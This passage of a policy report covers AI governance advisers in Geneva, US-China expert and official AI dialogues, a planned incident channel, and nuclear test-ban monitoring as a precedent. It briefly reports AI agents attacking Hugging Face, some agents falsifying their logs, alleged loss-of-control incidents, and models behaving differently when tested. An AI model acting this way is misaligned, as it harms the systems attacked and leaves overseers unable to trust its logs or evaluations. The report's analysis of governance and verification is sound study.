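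The field is small, so these institutes are less separate than they appear in the table. Maxime Stauffer co-wrote a 30-author paper on AI summits with Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. The other co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, two researchers at Google DeepMind and members of Concordia AI. The Geneva Science-Policy Interface gave the Simon Institute one of its first grants. When a diplomat hears the same advice from Oxford and from two offices in Geneva, it may therefore all come from the same circle of experts.

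### Do the briefings change anything?

Most claims of influence come from the institutes themselves or from people promoting their events. The Luma event listing *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute* describes the institute as well respected among diplomats. Another listing, The GenAI Collective's *Behind the Scenes of Global AI Diplomacy*, credits the institute with supporting the UN Scientific Panel and facilitating direct discussions with China. UNIDIR claims that its work transcends geopolitical barriers. These statements may be true, but they are not evidence of influence.

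In its first year, the Simon Institute received about CHF 144,000 (roughly $156,000), held 18 events with 504 attendees, published 14 texts and built a database of 270 contacts. These figures show that two founders, only one of them full-time, worked hard on a small budget, but not whether their work changed any official's decisions.

The founders did try to estimate the value of one event. In November 2021 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sent biosecurity researchers to a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva, and the Simon Institute organised a dinner for them with senior diplomats. The dinner cost $6,000 to $7,000, including staff time. A biosecurity grantmaker said they would have paid about $50,000 for it, seven to eight times its cost. But this estimate reflects the dinner's value to a donor who already shared the organisers' concerns, and the diplomats might have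 valued it much less.

The founders acknowledged that their estimates were educated guesses at best. A commenter on the review could not tell how much the institute had added, because it mostly worked with partners. The commenter also doubted that the UN matters much, since the US and Russia agreed New START, their nuclear weapons treaty, outside it. The commenter still thought a grant made sense because it had a small chance of a large benefit.

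Other organisations' decisions give some evidence of how the institute was regarded, but they don't show what it changed. The Swiss government signed a CHF 50,000 agreement with the institute for a project on governing existential risk, and a UN office put its name on a joint report. Both suggest that officials considered the institute useful. Founders Pledge, a charity evaluator, called it promising but found its track record too short to recommend it.

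The public record of the 2025 negotiations shows less success for outside advisers. Morse and colleagues based their design on the official draft of 19 March, so delegates could have inserted their proposals directly. But states adopted neither their council nor the government drafting that Pouget and colleagues had recommended. The trusted-spaces briefing on deception took place a month before the first Dialogue, whose co-chairs listed nothing specific about deception among the areas of convergence. One briefing was unlikely to change that, but the result is not evidence that the briefing succeeded.

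The UN published successive drafts of the resolution, so a researcher could get better evidence by checking whether an institute's dated proposals appeared in the next version. A match would be weak evidence of influence if several delegations or NGOs had already made the same proposal, and stronger if the wording was distinctive and a delegate from the country that introduced it confirmed the source. Someone other than the institute should interview the delegate, because few diplomats would tell their hosts that a workshop was not useful.

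An institute could also test its courses by drawing lots to decide which missions take one this spring and which take it in the autumn. Before the second group starts, both groups would answer the same questions about AI. The smallest difference such a trial could reliably detect is roughly

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2 / n)

where n is the number of missions in each group and the effect is in standard deviations of the test score. The factor of 2.8 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 missions in each group, the answer is about 0.9, which is large but achievable for a course that teaches people something new. To detect half that effect, the institute would need 160 missions in total, or most of those in Geneva. The trial would show whether diplomats had learned something, though not whether they negotiated differently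 afterwards.

### A few funders

From the start, the Simon Institute depended on a small group of donors who could attach conditions. It applied six times to EA Funds, a grantmaker linked to the effective altruism movement, requesting about $600,000 in total and receiving $46,000. The funders worried about its limited experience and the harm that clumsy work with the UN could do. To stay coordinated with them, the founders agreed not to seek other grants above CHF 100,000 until March 2022.

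By July 2022 the institute had received $820,000 from the Future Fund and over $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. The Future Fund's money came from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November, and the fund closed. Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support* records a later grant of $1,461,194 over two years, about $730,000 a year, which is nearly five times the institute's income in its first year.

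A critic could object that donors like these decide what diplomats hear about. Open Philanthropy made its grant as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI, while the governments consulted before the Global Dialogue put capacity-building first. Even without instructions from its donor, an institute that needs its grant renewed will tend to choose subjects the donor cares about, and may not notice it is doing so.

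Defenders of philanthropic funding can reply that other funding also comes with conditions. A mission with three diplomats cannot pay for a course, and a government that pays for one may expect it to reflect its own position. Open Philanthropy gave general support, which leaves the institute free to choose its projects. The institute also publishes its fundraising history, so delegates can check who funded it. Its briefings on benefit-sharing suggest that it listens to developing countries as well as to donors.

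UNIDIR's centre handles the problem of bias better because its donors include hostile states, such as the US and Russia, that are unlikely to want the same conclusion. But all its donors may prefer that it avoid awkward conclusions, and because it needs money from five nuclear powers, it has a reason to be careful about criticising any of them.

Suddenly losing a funder may endanger a small institute more than pressure from one. The collapse of FTX, though unrelated to AI diplomacy, removed one of the field's largest donors within days. A diplomatic mission that relies on an institute's free advice should know how long the institute's funding will last.

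### Neutral briefing or advocacy

In 2022 the Simon Institute told potential donors that it had a rare chance to "inculcate longtermism and existential risk reduction" within the UN system. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is among the most important moral priorities of our time. A diplomat who had come to the institute for a neutral introduction to AI might be surprised by this aim.

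In 2022 the institute's founders said they did not make policy recommendations themselves and always worked with subject experts to provide policy ideas. By 2025 the institute was recommending designs for the UN panel and the Dialogue. Its donation page, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, lists educating diplomats alongside developing recommendations "to strengthen international oversight". The people who explain the options to a delegate may therefore favour one of them.

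The institute could fairly reply that it can be neutral between countries without being neutral about whether catastrophic risks matter, just as a public health institute can advise rival governments without being neutral about disease. It put its aims in its name and in public documents. UNIDIR does something similar. Its centre offers a "neutral" home for the debate on military AI, but the same web page quotes UNIDIR's director asking, "are we going to let machines target and kill humans?", which strongly suggests he thinks the answer should be no.

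The objection is stronger when it concerns what an institute leaves out. The founders wrote that they had to describe their work differently to researchers and to different UN agencies, some of which think in terms of security and others in terms of development or human rights. They planned to be open about these choices, and good teachers adapt to their audience. But a delegate who hears only the development version may not realise that the institute's main concern is catastrophe.

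Organisations that advocate openly avoid this difficulty. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, followed the same negotiations in 2025, and its *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called for an approach based on human rights. Delegates know what the organisation wants and can allow for that, but delegations that disagree with it may not invite it to explain anything.

An institute that both trains and advises diplomats could keep the two roles separate. Its introductory course would present the strongest case against worrying about loss of control of AI, preferably taught by someone who believes it, and the opening slide would list the institute's funders and its own policy recommendations. The institute would present its proposals for a negotiated text in a different session. This would take little effort and give delegates from sceptical governments less reason to stay away.

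### Relaying other people's measurements

PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) notes that national institutes, rather than the UN, test frontier models before release. An adviser in Geneva therefore has to rely on those institutes, a few nonprofits and the AI companies. If one of them makes a mistake, the adviser may pass it on to dozens of missions at once, in simpler words and with fewer caveats.

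A careful reader doesn't need access to a model to catch some mistakes, such as the swapped models in the summary of the joint testing exercise or the missing success rate in the UN report. An adviser who had read the original documents could have corrected both for a delegate, and many delegates have nobody else to do it.

Advisers can't detect other mistakes, such as a developer's redactions that change the meaning of an evaluation, or cheating that a tester overlooked. Checking for these is also expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of model credits, more than two and a half times what the Simon Institute received in its first year. One year of the Open Philanthropy grant would have covered the computing for fewer than two such investigations, even with nothing spent on salaries.

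An advisory institute could still afford one engineer, who could rerun public benchmarks on open-weight models, check how much a result depends on the test harness, and make sure live demonstrations are fair. For closed models, the institute could ask METR or AISI to review a briefing note before diplomats receive it. The review would take an hour or two and would probably catch most errors of interpretation, but it would not reveal flaws in the reviewer's own tests.

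## Unofficial dialogues between experts from rival states

An institute in Geneva can brief American and Chinese diplomats on the same test results, but usually in separate meetings. Unofficial dialogues bring experts from rival countries together. Most are Track 2 talks, and some are Track 1.5. The organisers hope the experts can work through ideas their governments aren't ready to discuss, and that officials will later take up some of those ideas.

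### How an unofficial dialogue works

A university, think tank or charity usually convenes the meeting, often with a partner from the other country. For example, Scott Singer, co-director of the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, convenes Track 2 dialogues, according to Carnegie's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The organisers' choice of guests strongly influences what the meeting can agree on. People who already worry about catastrophic risks are more likely to be invited and to accept.

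Many dialogues follow the Chatham House rule. Brookings, for example, published an anonymous summary of its July 2026 dialogue. Participants generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the government institutes, as well as more data on how AI systems behave in real use. Readers can't tell who held these views or which countries they came from. Anonymity lets participants speak freely, but it also makes the summary weak evidence of what any government would accept.

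A joint statement requires more of participants, because they sign it by name. Typically the organisers circulate a draft and the participants argue over the wording. Anyone who still objects can decline to sign, whereas a UN delegation can hold up a text that needs consensus. The statement therefore shows what the signatories agreed on, but not who refused to sign or why.

Participants who advise their governments can report back privately, and organisers can brief ministries. These conversations may matter more than the published statement, but they leave little evidence of whether the dialogue made a difference.

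### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together senior scientists. They met in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, as a signatory of the first three statements. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won both the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, signed the Beijing and Venice statements. Both men are prominent enough that few officials would refuse to meet them.

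In Beijing the scientists proposed red lines for AI development. As Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* summarises them, developers should not build systems that can autonomously copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators.

The Venice statement, dated 8 September 2024, was about how governments could enforce such limits. According to the summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), it had three main proposals:

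- Emergency preparedness. States would coordinate through an international body, and experts and safety authorities would set up incident reporting and contingency plans.
- A safety assurance framework. Developers of frontier AI would have to show their own governments that their systems will not cross the red lines.
- Independent research on verification, so that states can check claims about AI safety, including claims from other countries.

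Noema's text of the statement also suggests a penalty: states could refuse market access to companies that ignore global standards.

Signing the red lines is easier than testing whether an AI system has crossed them. By late 2026, Anthropic's models were helping to build their successors, but people still directed the research. Two signatories could reasonably disagree about whether these models "autonomously improve", so a treaty would need a way to measure this that settles the question.

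### The official talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but no regular series followed. In September 2026, the two countries held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

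Xi Jinping then visited Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he and Donald Trump agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's foreign ministry kept the term "AI" but said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference in wording did no harm here, but it would matter in an agreement that imposed obligations, because "super intelligence" could be read to cover only systems far more capable than today's.

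China also does not want the bilateral talks to replace wider ones. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman, asked whether the talks would be a sufficient framework for governing AI, said the UN should be the main channel. The US, by contrast, had voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel.

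Holding the AI dialogue inside the trade talks gave it senior leaders and a schedule, but also tied it to a trade truce that the two governments had extended only until January 2027. If the truce collapsed, the AI talks could stop for reasons unrelated to AI. Private experts could keep meeting as long as their governments still let them travel.

### What an incident channel needs

Neither government has published a definition of "incident". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. He also asked who would be at each end of the line.

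Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, set out the practical steps in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*:

1. Each government requires its own major AI companies to report serious incidents.
2. The two governments agree on a threshold above which one must notify the other.
3. Each side assigns technical staff to the channel, perhaps from its existing AI safety institutions.

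The first step may take longest, because a government can't pass on information about an incident until a company has noticed and reported it. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company did not find that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, Beijing would have had no explanation from Washington during that week.

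Experts expect different thresholds for reporting incidents through the channel. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo would expect a notice when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, a much lower threshold. California alleges 80 loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI alone. Reporting all of them would require many more staff, but reporting only serious harm would miss most of the early warnings.

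A government might not believe even a prompt notice from its rival. The Straits Times cites researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. The obvious evidence would be the agents' logs, but some of OpenAI's agents had falsified theirs. The receiving government would need engineers who can tell whether the logs are genuine, and the sender would have to hand over enough of them. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

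Unofficial dialogues suit this kind of problem because engineers can discuss what makes a log trustworthy without revealing any company's data or having to settle who was to blame for a real attack.

### The November meeting

Earlier in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to the newspaper's article *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

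Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). However, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned only keeping AI under human control, not limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An officer who approves a whole campaign and one who approves each strike are both "involved", so the two armies could behave very differently and both claim to comply.

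The dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News, but whether it took place is unconfirmed. The two governments had planned the promised exchange as a separate session with its own agenda and participants, so the presidents' conversation does not count.

### Did the Venice statement lead to the incident channel?

Scientists at IDAIS asked for incident reporting in September 2024, and two years later the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for incidents. The timing alone does not show that IDAIS influenced the agreement.

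The resemblance is only partial. The scientists wanted an international body with many members, while the governments created a line between two capitals. Bessent's interest in testing models before release overlaps with the safety assurance framework, but exchanging practices does not require any developer to prove anything. The announced terms include nothing like the independent research on verification. On 24 November, more than two years after the scientists had proposed an answer, Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) was still arguing that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

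No public evidence shows that the statement caused the agreement, and there are simpler explanations. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months before the summit, and nuclear powers already use incident hotlines, so officials could have had the idea without reading the scientists' proposals. To show influence, a researcher would need something like a dated memo in which an official used the Venice proposals, or an interview with a negotiator who remembered where the idea came from.

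Experts and officials do have contact with each other. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, spoke to core participants in US-China Track 2 dialogues, as well as a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* listed three subjects for the November dialogue: a shared classification of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a place for AI governance in broader exchanges that would also hear from other countries. People involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that time was very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues next.

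The article is better evidence than a similar phrase in two documents, because it reports that Track 2 participants discussed the official agenda shortly before a scheduled round. But it does not specify which ideas came from them. Beijing may also be using an account like this to test reactions to its own proposals by presenting them as expert opinion.

### Concordia AI

Experts from rival states will find it easier to talk if they can start from the same measurements. Concordia AI in Beijing tries to supply some, and it combines monitoring with international engagement more directly than METR or Epoch AI does.

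In November 2025 Concordia AI launched a platform to monitor the risks of frontier models from Chinese, American and European developers. It runs existing benchmarks on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Some benchmarks measure whether a model has a dangerous ability, and others whether it behaves safely, for example by refusing a harmful request. The platform reports both scores and combines them into a risk index.

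An adviser should pass on the two scores as well as the index. The index can rise because a model has learned more biology or because it refuses fewer dangerous questions, and these require different responses. A developer can strengthen refusals with more safety training, although users can often remove them if the model has open weights. Dangerous knowledge is hard to remove from a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

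Concordia AI uses existing benchmarks, so a team in California can rerun many of the tests on the same models, and each side can check the other's results. But models may have seen the answers to public benchmarks in training, and outsiders can't test unreleased models.

Concordia AI has a trust problem similar to the British institute's. It works under Chinese law, and an American official may wonder whether it could publish a finding that embarrassed Beijing. Reruns by foreign teams would help settle that. Other Chinese organisations are also looking for foreign partners. In July 2026, according to Brookings, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, called on organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks.

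So far, no test results from Concordia AI or anyone else appear in the reported terms of the US-China agreements. Shared data may have helped experts understand one another in private, but it has not visibly influenced what the governments signed.

### A student study of informal diplomacy

Ebner, Jamal and two other students at the Geneva Graduate Institute, a university for international affairs, studied informal diplomacy in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, an applied research project for 2025–26. They asked how conditions such as political priorities and institutional capacity affect which forms of this diplomacy can work and what they might achieve. The students combined desk research with a survey and interviews of experts. They focused on Latin America and used the African Union for comparison.

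The experts ranked military use of AI as the most severe catastrophic risk. They rated companies lowest of all the groups involved in governing AI, mainly because of their commercial motives and lack of transparency. They considered academics and civil society organisations the most trustworthy but thought these groups had too little power to shape the results.

Ebner and colleagues concluded that cooperation is most feasible on capacity-building, incident reporting and shared lists of risks, because none of these requires states to reveal sensitive details. They made five recommendations:

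- States should first create non-binding shared classifications of risk and multilateral incident reporting, with human rights built into the design.
- An international organisation should lead work on common standards.
- Companies should send engineers who build models, rather than policy staff or diplomats.
- Civil society organisations should have more say in setting standards and evaluating governance.
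- Regional efforts, especially in Latin America, should use informal dialogues that include people outside government.

The first recommendation closely matches what the US and China discussed a few months later, which suggests that the students judged well what rivals would accept. The third is also sensible because a developer's lobbyist can explain what the company wants, but an engineer can say whether a proposed test would work. This difference matters more because the experts distrust companies.

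The study's evidence that dialogues produce results is much weaker. Experts' opinions about what is feasible do not show that a dialogue has ever changed a policy. People who agree to discuss informal diplomacy may also think better of it than most officials do. Latin American countries mostly lack frontier AI developers and are not military rivals, so what works there may not work between Washington and Beijing. The study is student research that diplomats can use as a source of ideas, but not as proof.

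### Can experts prepare an official agreement?

Supporters of unofficial dialogues often cite the Pugwash Conferences, where American and Soviet scientists met from 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The conferences continued for decades, which gave participants time to get to know one another, and some participants also advised their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are much newer, and companies hold much of the knowledge about AI, whereas government laboratories held much of the knowledge about nuclear weapons.

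Personal trust would be most valuable in the first hours after an incident. A Chinese scientist who has spent several days arguing with an American evaluator can probably tell whether the evaluator is being evasive. But the scientist would still have to persuade officials in Beijing, who have never met the evaluator and may suspect that both are naive.

Chinese experts' response to American calls for a slowdown shows that the two sides can agree on the science and still disagree on policy. On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published new warnings calling for more caution. That week, at a forum in Hong Kong, leading Chinese experts rejected the idea of slowing down, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua, agreed that AI had begun to improve itself but did not think slowing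 development was the right response. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that development comes first and that any restrictions should target systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own goals.

These experts did not speak for the Chinese government, but their position is close to what it would probably say, so they are more useful as guides to what Beijing might accept than as independent critics. The signatories of the IDAIS statements may agree with one another more than either government agrees with them, so their statements may be a weaker guide to what the governments would accept.

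The Hong Kong forum also revealed some common ground. The Chinese experts favoured cooperation with the US on safety, and DonanımHaber reports that Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Triolo, an American consultant, had named mandatory reporting as the first requirement for an incident channel, so he and Gong could draft that part together even though they disagree about much else.

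Political limits remain even where experts agree. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne. A statement by scientists would not have prevented this. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

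Experts can probably do most good on narrow questions that officials have already decided to discuss. The definition of an incident is one, and the experts could test their shared vocabulary instead of assuming it. Suppose an American and a Chinese team each read the same 50 past incidents and mark the ones that should trigger a notice. Each team marks 10, and they agree on 40 of the 50 cases. That sounds like good agreement, but two teams that each marked 10 cases at random would agree on about 34. A standard measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

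κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. In this example, the two teams marked 15 different incidents between them but had only 5 in common. They should discuss the other 10, and could send the hardest ones to the officials before the next round of talks.

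## Monitoring built alongside a treaty: the nuclear test ban and proposals for AI

In 1976 governments set up the Group of Scientific Experts in Geneva, where seismologists worked alongside disarmament diplomats for 20 years. The Group designed a network for detecting nuclear explosions long before any treaty required one, and that network now serves the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The Group's work is the fullest precedent for combining technical monitoring with diplomacy, although differences between AI and nuclear weapons make parts of it hard to copy.

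### Why diplomats needed seismologists

Explosions in the air or the sea are easy to detect. A deep underground explosion may release no radioactive debris, leaving seismic waves as the only evidence, and earthquakes also produce seismic waves.

In July 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether a monitoring network could distinguish nuclear explosions from earthquakes. Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, describes a plan, never carried out, for a network of about 170 monitoring posts. It would have identified 90% of earthquakes equal in strength to a five-kiloton explosion. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of conventional explosive.) Inspectors would have had to investigate the rest. The Soviet side expected about 20 such unidentified events a year and the American side 100, so the two governments already disagreed widely about how many inspections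 a ban would need.

A government's own figures could also be unreliable. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that no station more than 400 km away had detected its first fully contained underground test, in 1957. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording from Alaska. But Console notes that the recording contained many other signals of similar strength within 24 hours.

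The partial test ban agreed by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union in 1963 did not cover underground tests. According to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, seismologists could not yet verify a ban on them. The three worked for NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, and helped build the monitoring system, so they know it well but are not neutral about its success.

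### The Group of Scientific Experts

After another inconclusive meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that occasional conferences would never produce a working system. They wanted a permanent group with a clear political mandate. The disarmament conference created one on 22 July 1976 and asked it to specify a network of stations, the links between them, and centres to process the data.

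The Soviet Union and Britain missed the first session but joined within the next three sessions. Chinese experts were attending by 1986. In 20 years the Group had only two chairs, both Swedish, and one scientific secretary, Frode Ringdal of NORSAR. The Global Dialogue lacks this continuity because its co-chairs change at every meeting.

The Group divided its data into two levels. Level I was a short description of each signal, including its arrival time and strength. Level II was mainly the full recording, which a country would send only if another asked about a particular event. Sending every full recording was impractical because the telex lines of the 1970s carried about 80 bits per second.

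The stations themselves improved too. An array is a group of seismometers spread over an area. A computer shifts their recordings so that a passing wave lines up, and then adds them together. The signal grows in proportion to the number of sensors, N, while random noise grows only with its square root, so

improvement in signal-to-noise ratio ≈ √N

NORSAR's original array had 132 short-period sensors in 22 clusters of six, enough to improve the signal-to-noise ratio by up to about 11.5 times. In 1985 the institute opened a smaller, more advanced array and held a workshop for the whole disarmament conference, where diplomats could see the equipment and question the people who ran it. Ringdal and colleagues report that 84 people from 41 countries came.

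### Three technical tests

| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | January 1995 to February 2000 |
| Participants | 37 countries, 75 stations | 34 countries, 60 stations | Over 50 countries, and eventually over 200 facilities |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Arlington, Virginia |
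| Data | Level I | Levels I and II | Continuous monitoring, at first seismic only |

The first test was mainly about communication. Stations sent their measurements over the network that weather services use, and in many parts of the world the data arrived intact. The Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) acknowledges that the stations were very unevenly spread, because their locations depended on which countries had volunteered.

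In its March 1986 progress report, the Conference on Disarmament (1986) recorded that some delegations wanted to link the Group's future work to progress on a treaty, while others replied that this went beyond the Group's technical responsibilities. Both positions had merit. Linking the research to the negotiations could have stalled it whenever the talks stalled, but without a link the experts might have spent years on a system that no government intended to use.

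The second test was more demanding, and the results were mixed. About 20% of the 65,000 reported signals arrived late, and for more than half of the signals the centres could find no matching event. The Conference on Disarmament (1991) also published how often the four centres agreed. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four centres, and 60% by at least three.

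The third joint exercise by government AI testing institutes did not show whether different teams would reach the same verdict. To find out, several institutes could mark the same transcripts independently and publish how often they agreed, even if they rarely did.

For the third test, the Group replaced the four centres with one prototype centre, whose bulletins listed 99,212 events, or about 53 a day. Analysts from many countries worked there. The test was running while diplomats negotiated the treaty in Geneva between 1994 and 1996. Their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, required them to take the Group's work into account.

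### The move to Vienna

The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The Group had held its last meeting the month before. A preparatory commission in Vienna took over its work, and many of the Group's members joined the commission's staff or represented their countries in its working group on verification. Engineers finished moving the prototype centre's software to Vienna in early 2002.

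The full system will have 337 facilities, 303 of which had been certified by 2021. They detect seismic waves, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. They have also supplied data after natural disasters, including the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. This gives members a reason to pay for the network even if nobody tests a nuclear bomb.

The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and some still have not. The monitoring network works anyway, and according to Ringdal and colleagues, it detected the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017.

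When the Cold War ended and negotiations became possible, the negotiators already had the Group's tested design for the most difficult part of the treaty, and they finished in under three years. A critic could argue that the Group also gave governments an excuse for delay, since they could cite its meetings as progress while they kept testing bombs, and that may be true of some governments.

### Who decides that a test took place

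The international data centre in Vienna collects and processes the data and sends the results to every member. Each state, rather than the centre, judges whether a country has broken the treaty, using the centre's data and any other information it has. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, instead has its own secretariat assess compliance.

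North Korea's third test, in 2013, illustrates the division of labour:

1. Detect. On 12 February, 94 of the network's seismic stations recorded an event in North Korea.
2. Process. The centre sent members its first automatic estimates a little over an hour later, before North Korea had announced the test. Its analysts then refined the estimates and put the magnitude at 4.9.
3. Report. The commission presented the findings to the treaty's signatories in a special session.
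4. Judge. Governments consulted their own experts. NORSAR gave the Norwegian government details that the Vienna secretariat has no mandate to provide.
5. Respond. The UN Security Council condemned the test unanimously on 7 March.
6. Confirm. In April a station in Japan detected radioactive xenon, in proportions that fitted an explosion about 55 days earlier.

The Security Council therefore acted a month before the radioactive evidence arrived. This was an easy case because North Korea had announced the test.

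Even so, governments could disagree about the size of the bomb. Seismologists often relate magnitude m to yield Y, in kilotons, with a formula of the form

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

where a and b depend on the local geology. Values for the hard rock of the old Soviet test site in Kazakhstan (a = 4.45, b = 0.75) give about 4 kilotons for a magnitude of 4.9. Values for the American test site in Nevada (a = 3.92, b = 0.81) give about 16. Two governments could receive identical data from Vienna and draw quite different conclusions about North Korea's progress.

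### What the separation protects and what it costs

The secretariat never has to accuse a member that hosts its monitoring stations and helps fund it. A government that distrusts international officials can join without accepting their judgments, which probably made the treaty easier to sign.

Shared data also make false accusations harder to sustain. In August 1997, American officials suspected that Russia had carried out a nuclear test in the Arctic. Independent seismologists used recordings from several countries to locate the event beneath the Kara Sea, away from the test site, and concluded that it was an earthquake. The US government later accepted that it was not a nuclear explosion.

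The main drawback is that every state needs its own experts or has to trust another country's. Norway pays NORSAR to keep staff on duty around the clock, but even NORSAR's funding fell for years before recovering to roughly its 1999 level in real terms. NORSAR has trained specialists in Central Asia, but a country without such help may adopt an ally's interpretation.

The system also does not produce an authoritative verdict, so a state friendly to the accused can always say that the evidence is unclear. Once the treaty is in force, a member will be able to request an on-site inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 states on the organisation's executive council will have to approve it.

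### What outsiders can observe in AI

An underground nuclear explosion sends seismic waves across borders whether or not the government responsible agrees, so the United States could study Soviet tests from Norway, where the geology was favourable. Outsiders cannot measure what an unreleased AI model can do from a distance, because somebody has to give the model tasks, and the company that owns it controls who may do so.

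| Part of AI development | What outsiders can see without consent | What needs consent |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Large buildings, power supplies, some chip sales | Exact number of chips and how the company uses them |
| Training | Signs that a large data centre is busy | Whether it is training a model, and for how long |
| Abilities of a model with open weights | Almost everything that tests can reveal | The training data |
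| Abilities of a closed model | Behaviour of the public product, while the company allows access | Unreleased versions and raw reasoning |
| Safeguards and internal use | Published policies | Logs, staff and internal systems |
| Incidents | Damage that a victim notices and reports | The cause, and incidents that stayed inside the company |

Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI to the seismic waves from a nuclear test. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, suggest that overseeing data centres could reveal large training runs, and that automated monitoring might allow closer inspection without exposing secrets. But they expect this to depend more on negotiated access than on what states can observe from outside. Negotiators struggled to agree on verification for chemical weapons and failed to agree on it for biological weapons.

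The signal from AI training is also getting weaker, whereas a five-kiloton explosion shakes the ground as much today as it did in 1958. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. Inspectors who looked only for the most expensive training runs would soon miss models as capable as those that had alarmed them a few years earlier.

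Countries can try to hide nuclear explosions too, for example by setting them off in a large cavity that muffles the seismic waves. But some AI models can distinguish a test from real use and could behave differently when tested, a problem that seismic monitoring does not have. The test ban also forbids every nuclear explosion, however small, while most AI proposals would allow development up to a threshold that states would have to define and measure.

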